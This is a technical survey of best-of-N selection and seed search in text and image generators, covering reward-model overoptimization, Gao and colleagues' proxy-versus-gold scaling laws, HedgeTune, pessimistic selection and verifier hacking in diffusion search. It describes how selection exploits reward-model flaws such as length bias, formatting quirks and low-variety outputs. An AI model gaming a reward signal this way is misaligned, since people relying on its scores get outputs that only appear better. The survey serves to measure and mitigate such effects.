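The derivation replaces each reply's score with its percentile u among all the replies the model might give, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single random draw is equally likely to have any u. The best of N draws falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so the density of the winner's percentile is N × u^(N−1). The winner's average ln u is −1/N, so the average logarithm of that density is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The formula is exact if no two replies tie. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an upper bound that is tight under some assumptions.

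The divergence also limits the possible gain. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if true quality is normally distributed across replies, no selection rule with a divergence of K can raise average quality by more than √(2K) standard deviations. The last column below gives the gain from best-of-N with a perfect scorer, which is the expected maximum from the first section.

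| N | KL divergence | Upper limit on the gain | Gain with a flawless scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |

A useless reward model would produce the same KL figures, provided it always gave the same reply the same score, because the figures measure how far the replies have moved, not whether they have improved.

### Gold and proxy reward models

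Measuring that improvement with people takes a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, scored 100,000 pairs of replies, and the higher-scoring reply in each pair was always labelled as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then ran best-of-N with a proxy as the scorer and recorded the gold score of each winner. The replies came from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

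The proxy score kept rising with N, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold gain closely followed

gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that d. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it at N up to 60,000, and it held.

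The gain falls slowly as N increases past the peak. With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gain reaches its peak of 0.8 at a divergence of 4, or N of about 150, and is still 0.53 at N = 60,000. Best-of-16 already achieves 0.72, or 90% of the peak. A modest N therefore protects against overshooting while giving up little of the gain.

Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between proxy and gold scores as the amount by which actual reward falls short of predicted reward. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up better under heavy selection. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not raise the gold score. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because its replies were better to begin with,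 but its gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

For single prompts the pattern is much less regular. Gao and colleagues show the winners for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| N | Winning reply | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
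| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Once the sample contained enough wrong answers, the proxy scored one of them above the right answer. The gold model also ranked the pothole above the sponge. Gold scores are predictions of what people want, so they can be wrong too.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in September 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and selected among up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold gain rose almost linearly with √(log M), which explained 99.2% of its variation. Log M explained 99.0%, so the two fits are hard to tell apart, while √M explained only 80.3%. With either fit, the returns from extra labels diminish quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises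 √(log M) by only 40%.

The theory in the same paper implies that the best divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a reward model trained on more comparisons can support a larger N. The reported peaks are slightly too high because Aouad and colleagues picked the best N and measured its performance on the same 128 prompts. This bias is probably small, since results for neighbouring values of N come from the same pool of replies and share most of their noise.

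### What the reward model's gain consists of

A reward model normally gives the same reply the same score every time, so its whole error is what Arbuzov's score model treats as lasting bias. Separating the shared part of that bias from the part specific to one scorer gives

score = true quality + systematic bias + idiosyncratic error

Systematic bias, such as a preference for long replies, is the part of a reward model's error that other models trained the same way would share. Idiosyncratic error is specific to one model and depends on things like which pairs happened to be in its training data.

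Suppose true quality accounts for 50% of the variance in the reward model's scores for the shop's refund replies, length bias for 20%, and error specific to each reply for 30%. If the three are independent and normally distributed, the top-scoring reply's lead divides in the same proportions on average. The figures below are in standard deviations of these scores.

| Part of the winner's lead | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
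|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Length bias | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Idiosyncratic error | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Total | 1.77 | 2.51 |

The shop can estimate the three parts by rescoring the winners with other scorers, adjusted to the same scale. A second reward model trained on new comparisons would have the same length bias but different idiosyncratic errors, so it would score the best-of-16 replies' lead at 0.89 + 0.35 = 1.24. Raters who do not care about length would put the lead at 0.89. The drop from 1.77 to 1.24 is the idiosyncratic part, and the drop from 1.24 to 0.89 is the length bias.

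In this simple model, true quality always rises with N, even if more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues prove the same result for normal quality and independent normal noise, using the reliability formula from the first section. They conclude that noise of this kind cannot explain why their gold scores fell. They attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may score longer answers higher without limit, and selection with a large N then picks answers far longer than any in those pairs.

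The shape of the fitted curve cannot separate systematic bias from idiosyncratic error, so a second scorer is still necessary. Gao and colleagues suggest, roughly, that α reflects ordinary noise and β reflects the proxy's failure on unfamiliar replies, but they also expect some systematic biases to behave like noise. If informative answers tend to be long, for example, a proxy may reward length itself, and selection then produces padding. That bias lowers the gold gain from the start without causing a later fall. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* similarly wrote that some of the noise effect can be cleanly separated but that "the rest is a bit blurry".

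Reward models have biases besides length. In slides for a course on training from human feedback, Lambert lists confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that trigger quirks in the reward model.

### Why the reward model cannot grade its own choice

The winning reply's reward-model score is not evidence of improvement, because the highest of several scores beats the average even when the scores are random. If a program gave each reply a random, normally distributed score, the best of 16 would still lead the average by an expected 1.77 standard deviations, the same as with a good reward model whose scores are normally distributed. The size of that lead depends on how many replies the system drew and doesn't measure their quality.

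An independent scorer avoids this problem only to the extent that its errors really are independent. If two scorers have errors of equal size with a correlation of ρ, the second scorer's estimate of the winner's lead is

second scorer's lead = lead × (real share + ρ × error share)

In the refund example, the real share is 0.5 and the two reward models share 40% of their error variance, so the second model reproduces 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the lead. If they shared 90%, it would reproduce 95%, and the shop might conclude that almost all of the gain was real. Agreement between two reward models is therefore weak evidence unless we know how their errors are related. Disagreement is more informative, because if the second model shows a much smaller lead, at least one of the two is wrong about the winners.

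Gao and colleagues warn that results from their synthetic gold model might not carry over to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated. Their gold and proxy models had the same architecture, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels. The proxies would have learned a bias in the gold model as if it were quality, so the measured gap between proxy and gold scores would not include that bias.

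Human raters are better placed to judge the chosen replies because they can notice mistakes that reward models share. Their ratings can show whether people prefer those replies to ordinary ones. With 400 comparisons, a measured win rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so a test of that size could confirm a true win rate of 60% but would often miss one of 53%.

Raters cannot show that the replies they prefer are actually better. If the reward model scores long replies higher because the people who labelled its training data preferred them, new raters may well prefer them too. Gao and colleagues note that labellers sometimes choose what only appears to match their intent, citing a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. To test for a shared length bias, the shop can ask raters to compare chosen replies with ordinary replies of the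 same length. It can also look at outcomes, such as whether the customer had to write again.

Gains can be checked most reliably on problems with known answers, because comparing a final number with the answer key leaves little room for bias shared with the reward model. Alignment outcomes such as harmlessness or helpfulness have no answer key, so researchers usually rely on another model's judgement. The rest of this section covers experiments of both kinds, and the best-measured gains are in task accuracy rather than alignment.

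### Finding the best N

If true quality rises and then falls, the natural remedy is to stop at the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the peak the hacking threshold, and their algorithm HedgeTune estimates where it is. HedgeTune needs a calibration set of replies that have both a reward-model score and a true score. The true scores may come from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every request. The algorithm then works as follows:

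1. Convert the reward-model scores into percentiles, u.
2. Use the true scores to estimate average true quality at each percentile, q(u).
3. Calculate the expected quality of the best of N, which is the average of q(u) weighted by the density N × u^(N−1).
4. Find the N at which the derivative of this average is zero, then round to a whole number.

Suppose the true quality of a refund reply is q(u) = u − 0.5u^20, where u is the reply's percentile by reward model score, written as a fraction. Quality rises with the score up to the 89th percentile and then drops quickly, so the highest-scoring replies are no better than the median one. The expected quality of the best of N is N/(N + 1) − 0.5N/(N + 20), which peaks at N = 8.

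| N | Winner's average percentile | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.57 |

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for best-of-N and similar methods, average true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

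The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Adding 0.4u^2000 to the refund example makes roughly the top 0.05% of replies good again. Average quality is then 0.75 at N = 8, 0.58 at N = 200 and 0.83 at N = 10,000, so it changes direction twice. Quality on the sponge riddle also fell and recovered, though that was only one prompt. HedgeTune users should therefore calculate expected quality over a whole range of N instead of trusting the first peak. This takes almost no extra computation once the calibration scores exist.

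In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues created the disagreement between proxy and true scores themselves. They generated 60,000 replies to one summarisation prompt with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and made the two scores identical except among the top-scoring replies, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. When the scores disagreed only for the top 5% of replies, a tuned, softer form of selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

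Their second experiment was closer to practice. A 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 12,600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores. The researchers trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong, and tested each proxy on 800 prompts. In the runs where the gold score rose and then fell as N increased, choosing N well kept the score at its peak. In some runs, the proxy's scores disagreed with the gold scores throughout, and it was best to ignore the proxy and return an ordinary reply.

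This is good evidence that tuning can avoid the fall, but it assumes access to the scores that best-of-N was supposed to make unnecessary, so those scores should be counted among the resources the method uses. The peak is also a maximum over many settings, so the expected gain at the chosen N should be estimated on prompts that were not used to choose it.

### Selecting less greedily

Soft best-of-N draws N replies and picks one at random, favouring high scores. The chance of choosing a reply is proportional to exp(β × score), where β controls how strongly the score counts. With β = 0, every reply is equally likely, as in plain sampling. As β grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. If scores are percentiles on a 0-to-1 scale and β = 8, a reply at the 95th percentile is 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as one at the 85th.

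Aminian and colleagues tested this on harmlessness. Olmo-2, a 1-billion-parameter model, answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, with N up to 256, and a language-model judge gave the harmlessness scores that were treated as true. With a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, the plotted scores ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85. With a weaker 7-billion-parameter one, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N and soft best-of-N declined less, but the plotted scores stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52. The choice of reward model therefore mattered far more than the choice between soft and ordinary best-of-N. The judge may share some of the reward models' biases because it is also a language model.

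Khalaf and colleagues propose another variant, Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of replies for each prompt and returns the best. It comes very close to the best possible trade-off between reward-model score and KL divergence, with only one setting to tune. Like soft best-of-N, it limits the reward model's overall influence on the choice of reply without identifying which scores are wrong.

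#### Penalising unfamiliar replies

*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a method that tries to identify wrong reward-model scores. It trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary replies. The network's error is larger on replies unlike those it has seen, so the error measures how unfamiliar a reply is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from each reply's reward-model score and returns the reply with the highest result. This is a form of pessimism, because it marks down options whose value is uncertain.

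The experiments measured task accuracy using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and N up to 512. The researchers trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and also tested it on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
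|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty clearly reduced the damage from a large N. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, so those results are stronger evidence that the reward model was poor than that combining the two scores helps.

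Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the reply that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that did not end in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct solution in the required format from 976th place to first. A penalty that mostly rewards correct formatting would help on any test that requires a specific format, but might do little for the shop's refund replies.

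The best accuracy at any N is the maximum of ten values, so it is slightly inflated in every row of the table. The combined method also has a penalty weight, and the researchers tried six weights on GSM8K. If they chose the weight from those results, the combined method's best accuracy is the maximum of up to 60 values, compared with ten for the plain reward model.

### The dispute over whether best-of-N is optimal

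Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that best-of-N has a deeper flaw. They measure a reward model's accuracy by its root-mean-square error, ε, on ordinary replies. They measure a method's performance by its regret, the amount by which its average true reward falls short of a good comparison policy's. Their bound on the regret of best-of-N has two parts. The first shrinks roughly as 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good reply. The second grows as ε√N, because a larger sample also includes more replies that the reward model overrates.

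Even at the best N, the worst-case regret is about ε^(2/3), while the theoretical minimum is about ε. With an error ε of 0.01, these are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants and other factors. The gap exists because N must be large enough to find good replies but small enough to limit the harm from scoring errors.

Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, separates these jobs. It computes a threshold from the scores of the N replies and a caution setting, β. A larger β means more caution here, but less in soft best-of-N. The method never chooses replies below the threshold, and it chooses each of the others with probability proportional to its lead over the threshold. Suppose the only possible replies are four equally likely ones with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. The average lead, counting replies below the threshold as zero, must equal β, so the threshold is 0.65. The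 top two replies have leads of 0.25 and 0.15, so the method returns them 62.5% and 37.5% of the time. Best-of-N would almost always return the first if N were large. Huang and colleagues prove that their method achieves the minimum regret, up to a constant factor, when β is set well, and that its guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a different conclusion using different measures. Adam Block also co-wrote the paper by Huang and colleagues and *From Curiosity to Caution*, so he is partly revising his own view. Sriraman and Block judge a reward model by how often it puts two ordinary replies in the wrong order, and a method by its win rate, which is how often its reply is truly better than an ordinary one. On these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the method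 of Huang and colleagues can be arbitrarily worse than a new variant that Sriraman and Block propose.

They argue for the change on the grounds that people usually say only which reply they prefer, so the size of a "true" reward may have no clear meaning. Best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes the mean squared error but not which reply is chosen.

The argument against win rate is that it ignores how much is at stake in each comparison. Suppose a shop uses a method whose replies, compared with ordinary ones, save it $1 in 90% of cases and cost it $50 in the other 10%, perhaps by promising refunds it does not owe. The win rate is 90%, but the shop loses an average of $4.10 per reply. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a reward model can rank replies well without guaranteeing a good average reward. Win rate seems better for ordinary chat, where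 most differences are matters of taste, but average reward seems better where a few replies can do serious harm.

The two papers are mathematically consistent, and they agree that Best-of-N still suffers from reward hacking when N is too large, so the claim that it is optimal applies only after tuning. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalises replies the original model was unlikely to produce. They prove that it achieves an optimal win rate with suitable tuning and that its performance does not decay as N grows.

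### The equal-budget test for guided decoding

Guided decoding uses a reward model while generating a reply. The system might generate several possible next passages, score each partial reply, keep the best and continue from there. Like best-of-N, this uses extra computation to choose between candidates, so the fair baseline is best-of-N with the same number of generated tokens and scorer calls.

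A best-of-N baseline often can't match a guided method on both tokens generated and scorer calls. Suppose the shop's refund replies are 100 tokens long, and a guided method writes them in five passages of 20 tokens, trying eight versions of each passage. It generates 800 tokens and calls the scorer 40 times per reply. Best-of-8 generates the same number of tokens but makes only eight scorer calls, while best-of-40 makes the same number of calls but generates 4,000 tokens. A paper can report both baselines or match total compute instead. If the scorer reads each partial reply from the beginning, it reads 2,400 tokens in total. If reading a token takes as much compute as generating one, the guided method uses as much compute as best-of-16, which generates 1,600 tokens and reads 1,600.

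Sriraman and Block apply this kind of test to the results of Huang and colleagues, whose method selects among complete replies. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly beat the more complicated method, either performing better or matching it with fewer samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* also reports that the method struggled to beat tuned best-of-N for most combinations of language model and reward model. The method's theoretical advantage has therefore not yet led to a consistent practical one. The algorithm as written draws N replies to compute its threshold and another N + 1 to choose from, so the baseline with the same number of samples is best-of-(2N + 1).

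The baseline should be allowed to use fewer than the maximum number of samples, because best-of-N can get worse as N grows. On GSM8K, selection with the familiarity penalty beat plain best-of-N by 9.6 points when both used N = 512, but by 3.3 points when each used its own best N. About two thirds of the 9.6-point lead therefore came from making the baseline use more samples than its best N. A stricter test would choose N for both methods on problems not used in the evaluation. It would also count the computation needed for the penalty, which *From Curiosity to Caution* puts at about the same order as running the reward model.

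## Searching over seeds in image generators

Best-of-N also works on images, where the candidates differ in the random noise the generator starts from. As with text, researchers usually measure alignment with scorers similar to the ones they use for selection, so the main question is how much of the gain remains when a different scorer, or people, judge the selected images.

### From a seed to a picture

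Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add varying amounts of random noise to real pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, a program called a sampler starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, using the model's predictions and the prompt. The seed is a number that fixes the starting noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early open model, this noise is a grid of 16,384 random numbers.

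A simple deterministic sampler computes each step as

new grid = old grid + (change in noise level) × v

where v is the direction that the model predicts from the old grid, the noise level and the prompt. Nothing in this formula is random, so the same seed, prompt and settings always give the same picture. Other samplers add fresh noise at every step, and the starting noise alone then no longer determines the result.

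With a deterministic sampler and a fixed scorer, a picture's score contains no sampling noise. If the designer wants only this one picture, the useful check is to score it with an independent scorer, as with the shop's refund replies.

Researchers measure the compute used in a search by counting model evaluations, which are single runs of the denoising model. If generating one image takes 50 evaluations, a best-of-16 search takes 800. This count excludes the time spent scoring the images.

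### Three search methods

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, compared three ways to spend extra evaluations. Random search is plain best-of-N over independent seeds. Zero-order search improves one starting noise little by little:

1. Draw a random starting noise.
2. Create several neighbours by changing it slightly.
3. Turn each neighbour into a picture and score it.
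4. Move to the best neighbour and repeat from step 2.

With four neighbours and 50 evaluations per picture, each round costs 200 evaluations.

Search over paths makes its choices partway through denoising:

1. Denoise several starting noises to an intermediate level.
2. Make several copies of each unfinished picture and add different fresh noise to each copy.
3. Denoise the copies by more than the noise just added, so that they end up cleaner than before.
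4. Predict the finished picture from each copy, score the predictions and keep the best few.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left, then keep the highest-scoring picture.

The last two methods stay close to their starting points, while random search can pick from anywhere in the noise space. Random search is therefore the quickest to find images that score highly, including those the scorer overrates.

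### Searching with the evaluation metric itself

Ma and colleagues first tested a model that draws objects from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They used 50 evaluations on each candidate and 250 on the final picture, and judged sets of 50,000 pictures with two standard metrics. The Inception Score is high when the Inception image classifier confidently recognises the pictures and they cover many categories. The FID (Fréchet inception distance), for which lower is better, compares the average and spread of the pictures' features with those of real photographs, so it also penalises a lack of variety.

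Each metric improved substantially when the search used it to choose seeds. These results include no held-out score, because the same metric was used to choose the seeds and to measure the gain. Ma and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since a real user rarely knows how the final evaluation will work.

They then selected with two other image models, CLIP and DINO, and kept the seed whose picture most strongly matched the intended category. The Inception Score improved again. This is better evidence, though still not fully independent, because one classifier chose the pictures and another judged them. Precision, which measures the quality of individual pictures, also rose. But recall, which measures how much of the variety in real pictures the generated set covers, fell as the search grew, and the FID got worse beyond a certain search size.

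Ma and colleagues call this **verifier hacking**, by analogy with reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The classifiers score one picture at a time, so they cannot detect repetition across a set. If a classifier gives its highest scores to wolves facing the camera, a search will keep choosing such wolves, and the set will lose variety even if each picture is good. Zero-order search and search over paths reduced the problem, but with larger steps zero-order search also lost variety, and its FID began to rise after about 1,000 evaluations.

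### How gains transfer between image scorers

For pictures made from written prompts, Ma and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev, a much larger model, and the 200 prompts of a benchmark called DrawBench. They selected with three scorers:

- The Aesthetic predictor estimates how attractive people would find a picture and ignores the prompt.
- CLIPScore measures how closely the picture matches the prompt.
- ImageReward is a reward model trained on people's ratings and rankings of pictures.

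A fourth option, the ensemble, ranks the candidates by each scorer and picks the one with the best average rank. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that can view images, graded the winners but was not used to select them. The table shows results for random search with 2,880 evaluations, enough for 96 candidates at 30 evaluations each. The first row shows the result for a single picture.

| Selected by | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Outside grader |
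|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting by CLIPScore raised ImageReward by 0.25, which is 41% of the 0.61 gain from selecting by ImageReward itself. If the scores are roughly normal, this ratio estimates the correlation between the two scorers across pictures generated from the same prompt. When selection on one scorer picks pictures L standard deviations above its mean, those pictures are on average L times the correlation above the mean on the other scorer, whereas selecting directly on the other scorer would give L.

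If transfer reflects the correlation between two scores, it should be the same in both directions. Between Aesthetic and ImageReward, it is 3% both ways. Between Aesthetic and CLIPScore, it is −18% and −19%, so improving either score slightly lowers the other. Transfer from ImageReward to CLIPScore is 27%, compared with 41% in the reverse direction, but the CLIPScore figures have only two decimals, and rounding could account for nearly all of that difference.

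A gain can be real even if it transfers poorly. The Aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so selecting by it can make pictures more attractive without making them follow the prompt any better. A designer who cares about the prompt should therefore not select by attractiveness. Another benchmark, T2I-CompBench, uses separate vision models to check details such as colours and textures. Selecting by Aesthetic lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while selecting by ImageReward raised it to 0.74.

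The outside grader's scores are the best evidence of a general gain in the FLUX experiment, and the ensemble scored highest on them. But most of that gain was in matters of taste. With 64 candidates, the grader's score rose by 7.8 points for originality and 5.4 for emotional resonance, compared with 4.5 for accuracy to the prompt and 0.6 for visual quality. Ma and colleagues did not ask people to confirm these ratings.

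The search used about 96 times as many evaluations as the single picture. Spending them all on extra denoising steps would have helped little, because quality levels off after a few dozen steps. Random search is the compute-matched baseline for the more elaborate searches. With the ensemble and the same 2,880 evaluations, random search did best, scoring 88.18 on the outside grader, compared with 87.25 for zero-order search and 86.84 for search over paths.

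Ma and colleagues report that PixArt-Σ, a smaller model, beat FLUX when only PixArt-Σ used search, with about a tenth of the compute. On the outside grader, PixArt-Σ scored 85.62 and FLUX scored 84.29. However, PixArt-Σ scored 84.67 without search, already more than FLUX, so search added only 0.95 points.

### Search on a preference-tuned model

Ma and colleagues also tested whether search still helps a model already trained on human preferences. They used a version of SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, tuned with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on pairs of outputs in which people preferred one to the other. Generating one image took 40 evaluations, and the search was allowed another 1,280, enough for 32 candidates.

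| Model | Evaluations | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 40 | 5.56 | 0.73 | 22.39 |
| SDXL with DPO | 40 | 5.59 | 0.74 | 22.54 |
| SDXL with DPO and search | 40 + 1,280 | 5.66 | 0.76 | 23.54 |

PickScore is another model of human preferences. Search raised it by 1.00 and DPO by 0.15, but this nearly sevenfold difference may overstate how much more effective search is. The search selected pictures using an ensemble of Aesthetic, CLIPScore and PickScore, which are all the scores in the table. The DPO result involves no such selection, because the tuned model made only one picture per prompt.

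As when a reward model is used to score the output it selected, the scores would have risen somewhat even if the scorers didn't measure quality at all. If all three gave random scores, the picture with the best average rank out of 32 would still score about one standard deviation above the mean on each. The table therefore shows that the search found pictures these scorers rate highly, but not how much better the pictures are. It also has no row for search on the untuned model, so it doesn't show how much DPO adds once search is available.

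Both gaps are smaller in the later experiments of *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026). They selected by ImageReward and checked the winners with GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detectors to test whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. GenEval was not used in the selection, and it measures how well images follow the prompt, which is one part of alignment.

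| Model | One picture | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 52.9% | 62.9% |
| SDXL with DPO | 58.1% | 65.7% |

Search on the tuned model therefore produced a real gain of 7.6 points at four times the compute. It added 10.0 points to the untuned model, so the benefits of tuning and search partly overlap. Best of 4 from the untuned model also beat a single picture from the DPO-tuned model, though tuning is done only once and search takes extra compute for every picture.

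### The best picture and the median picture

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for both the best picture from a search and a typical one. The experiments ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on DrawBench with 16 candidates at a time for 15 steps, or 240 pictures per prompt. ImageReward was used both to select pictures and to produce the scores below. CoSyNE is an evolutionary method that combines parts of high-scoring starting noises and adds small random changes.

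| Search | Best | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.38 |
| Zero-order | 1.46 | 0.97 |
| CoSyNE | 1.61 | 1.38 |

Random search draws 16 new seeds at each step without using the results of earlier steps. Its best score rises only because the expected maximum grows with the number of draws. If scores are normally distributed, that maximum goes from 1.77 standard deviations above the mean after one step to about 2.8 after 15. The median score of each new batch stays the same on average. Zero-order search and CoSyNE build new candidates from successful ones, so the whole batch moves towards noises that score well.

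Jajal and colleagues say that random search does not improve the median, but also that every method's median rises with more steps. Selection may explain this apparent conflict, because the reported median comes from the best population of the run. If "best" means the batch with the highest median, the best of 15 equally good batches would be about half a standard deviation above a typical batch by luck alone. Random search thus serves as a null run for the median, so a method's median should be compared with random search's 0.38 instead of zero.

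For a designer who needs one picture, the best score matters, and CoSyNE led random search there by 0.20. Its lead in the median score was much larger, at 1.00, which matters to someone who wants all 16 pictures. But the median does not measure variety, and CoSyNE's candidates quickly became alike, so its high median may come from 16 versions of nearly the same picture.

A high median does not rule out scorer error either. In another test, Jajal and colleagues searched for pictures with small file sizes. One evolutionary method, PGPE, reached 18.3 kB for the best picture and 20.2 kB for the median, compared with 66.9 and 105.4 kB for random search. Many of its pictures were plain or single-coloured and ignored the prompt. The best and median sizes both improved because the whole population exploited the same flaw in the objective.

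Only the population methods had equal budgets in this study. DNO, a competing method that adjusts the noise using gradients (the directions in which the reward increases), ran for 15 steps on one candidate and reached 0.71. Each DNO step takes more compute, and DNO improves with many more steps, so this score is a poor guide to how it would perform in a longer run.

### Newer searches and their evidence

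#### Trust-region search

*Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) combines broad and local search. The method uses the first 20% of its budget to try random seeds and keeps the best 15 as centres. It then tries changes to part of the noise around each centre, widening the range of changes after repeated successes and narrowing it after repeated failures. After every batch, it moves the centres to the best noises found so far.

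The main baselines had equal budgets of 400 scored pictures per prompt. On DrawBench with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average ImageReward was −0.16 for a single picture, 1.44 for random search, 1.50 for zero-order search and 1.62 for trust-region search, the new method. Random search achieves 1.60 of the 1.78-point gain, or 90%, and trust-region search adds the other 10%. With SDXL-Lightning, a fast version of SDXL, trust-region search scored 1.66 and CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser from 2001, scored 1.67. Rerunning the searches could easily reverse a gap that small.

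For pictures, Schweiger and colleagues report only the score that each search optimised. Without human ratings or an independent scorer, it is unknown how much of the gain carried over to other measures of quality, and some of the high-scoring pictures they show miss the point of the prompt. They also ran separate searches with HPSv2, another preference model, and could have scored each search's winners with the model used in the other search.

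Guimarães and Perona's experiments suggest what such a check might find. In their best-of-4 tests, selecting by ImageReward raised HPSv2 scores 47 to 65% as much as selecting by HPSv2 did. The share could be lower with 400 candidates, because stronger selection leaves more room for exploiting scorer errors. Both scorers were also trained on human preferences and may share some mistakes.

Schweiger and colleagues did evaluate trust-region search on measures outside the selection when they applied it to molecules and proteins. The share of stable molecules fell slightly, from 88.3% to 85.7%. For proteins 50 units long, the number of distinct structural groups per usable design fell from 0.71 to 0.30, a loss of variety like the one in the ImageNet experiments. Random search reduced it about as much, to 0.27.

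#### Attention-based selection

*Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (Zhang, Liu and Hong, 2026) selects seeds without a reward model. The method runs the first few denoising steps for many seeds and measures how strongly the generator links areas of the picture to the main nouns in the prompt, such as "kitten". It then finishes the images only for the seeds with the strongest links.

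This makes all four reported scorers (HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore and CLIP) independent of the selection, so their scores are held out. The gains are small and uneven. On DrawBench, average ImageReward rose from −0.24 to −0.20 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 0.01 to 0.28 with version 2.1. It stayed at 0.81 with Hunyuan-DiT, a newer model. These are averages over three pictures per prompt, so they describe typical results rather than the best one.

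The method used 71 to 73 evaluations per picture, while random seeds used 50, so three selected pictures took slightly more evaluations than four random ones. A fairer baseline would be to generate four random pictures, drop the one that ImageReward scores lowest, and compare the remaining three with the method's pictures using the other scorers. The main comparison uses automatic scorers, so it does not show whether people would notice the difference.

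#### Progressive seed pruning

The method of Guimarães and Perona starts with many seeds and drops the weak ones early. At each pruning point, it predicts the finished picture from the partly denoised one and scores the prediction with ImageReward. It starts with eight seeds, keeps four after a quarter of the steps and two after half, then finishes both and returns the better one. With 64 steps, this costs

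8 × 16 + 4 × 16 + 2 × 32 = 256 evaluations

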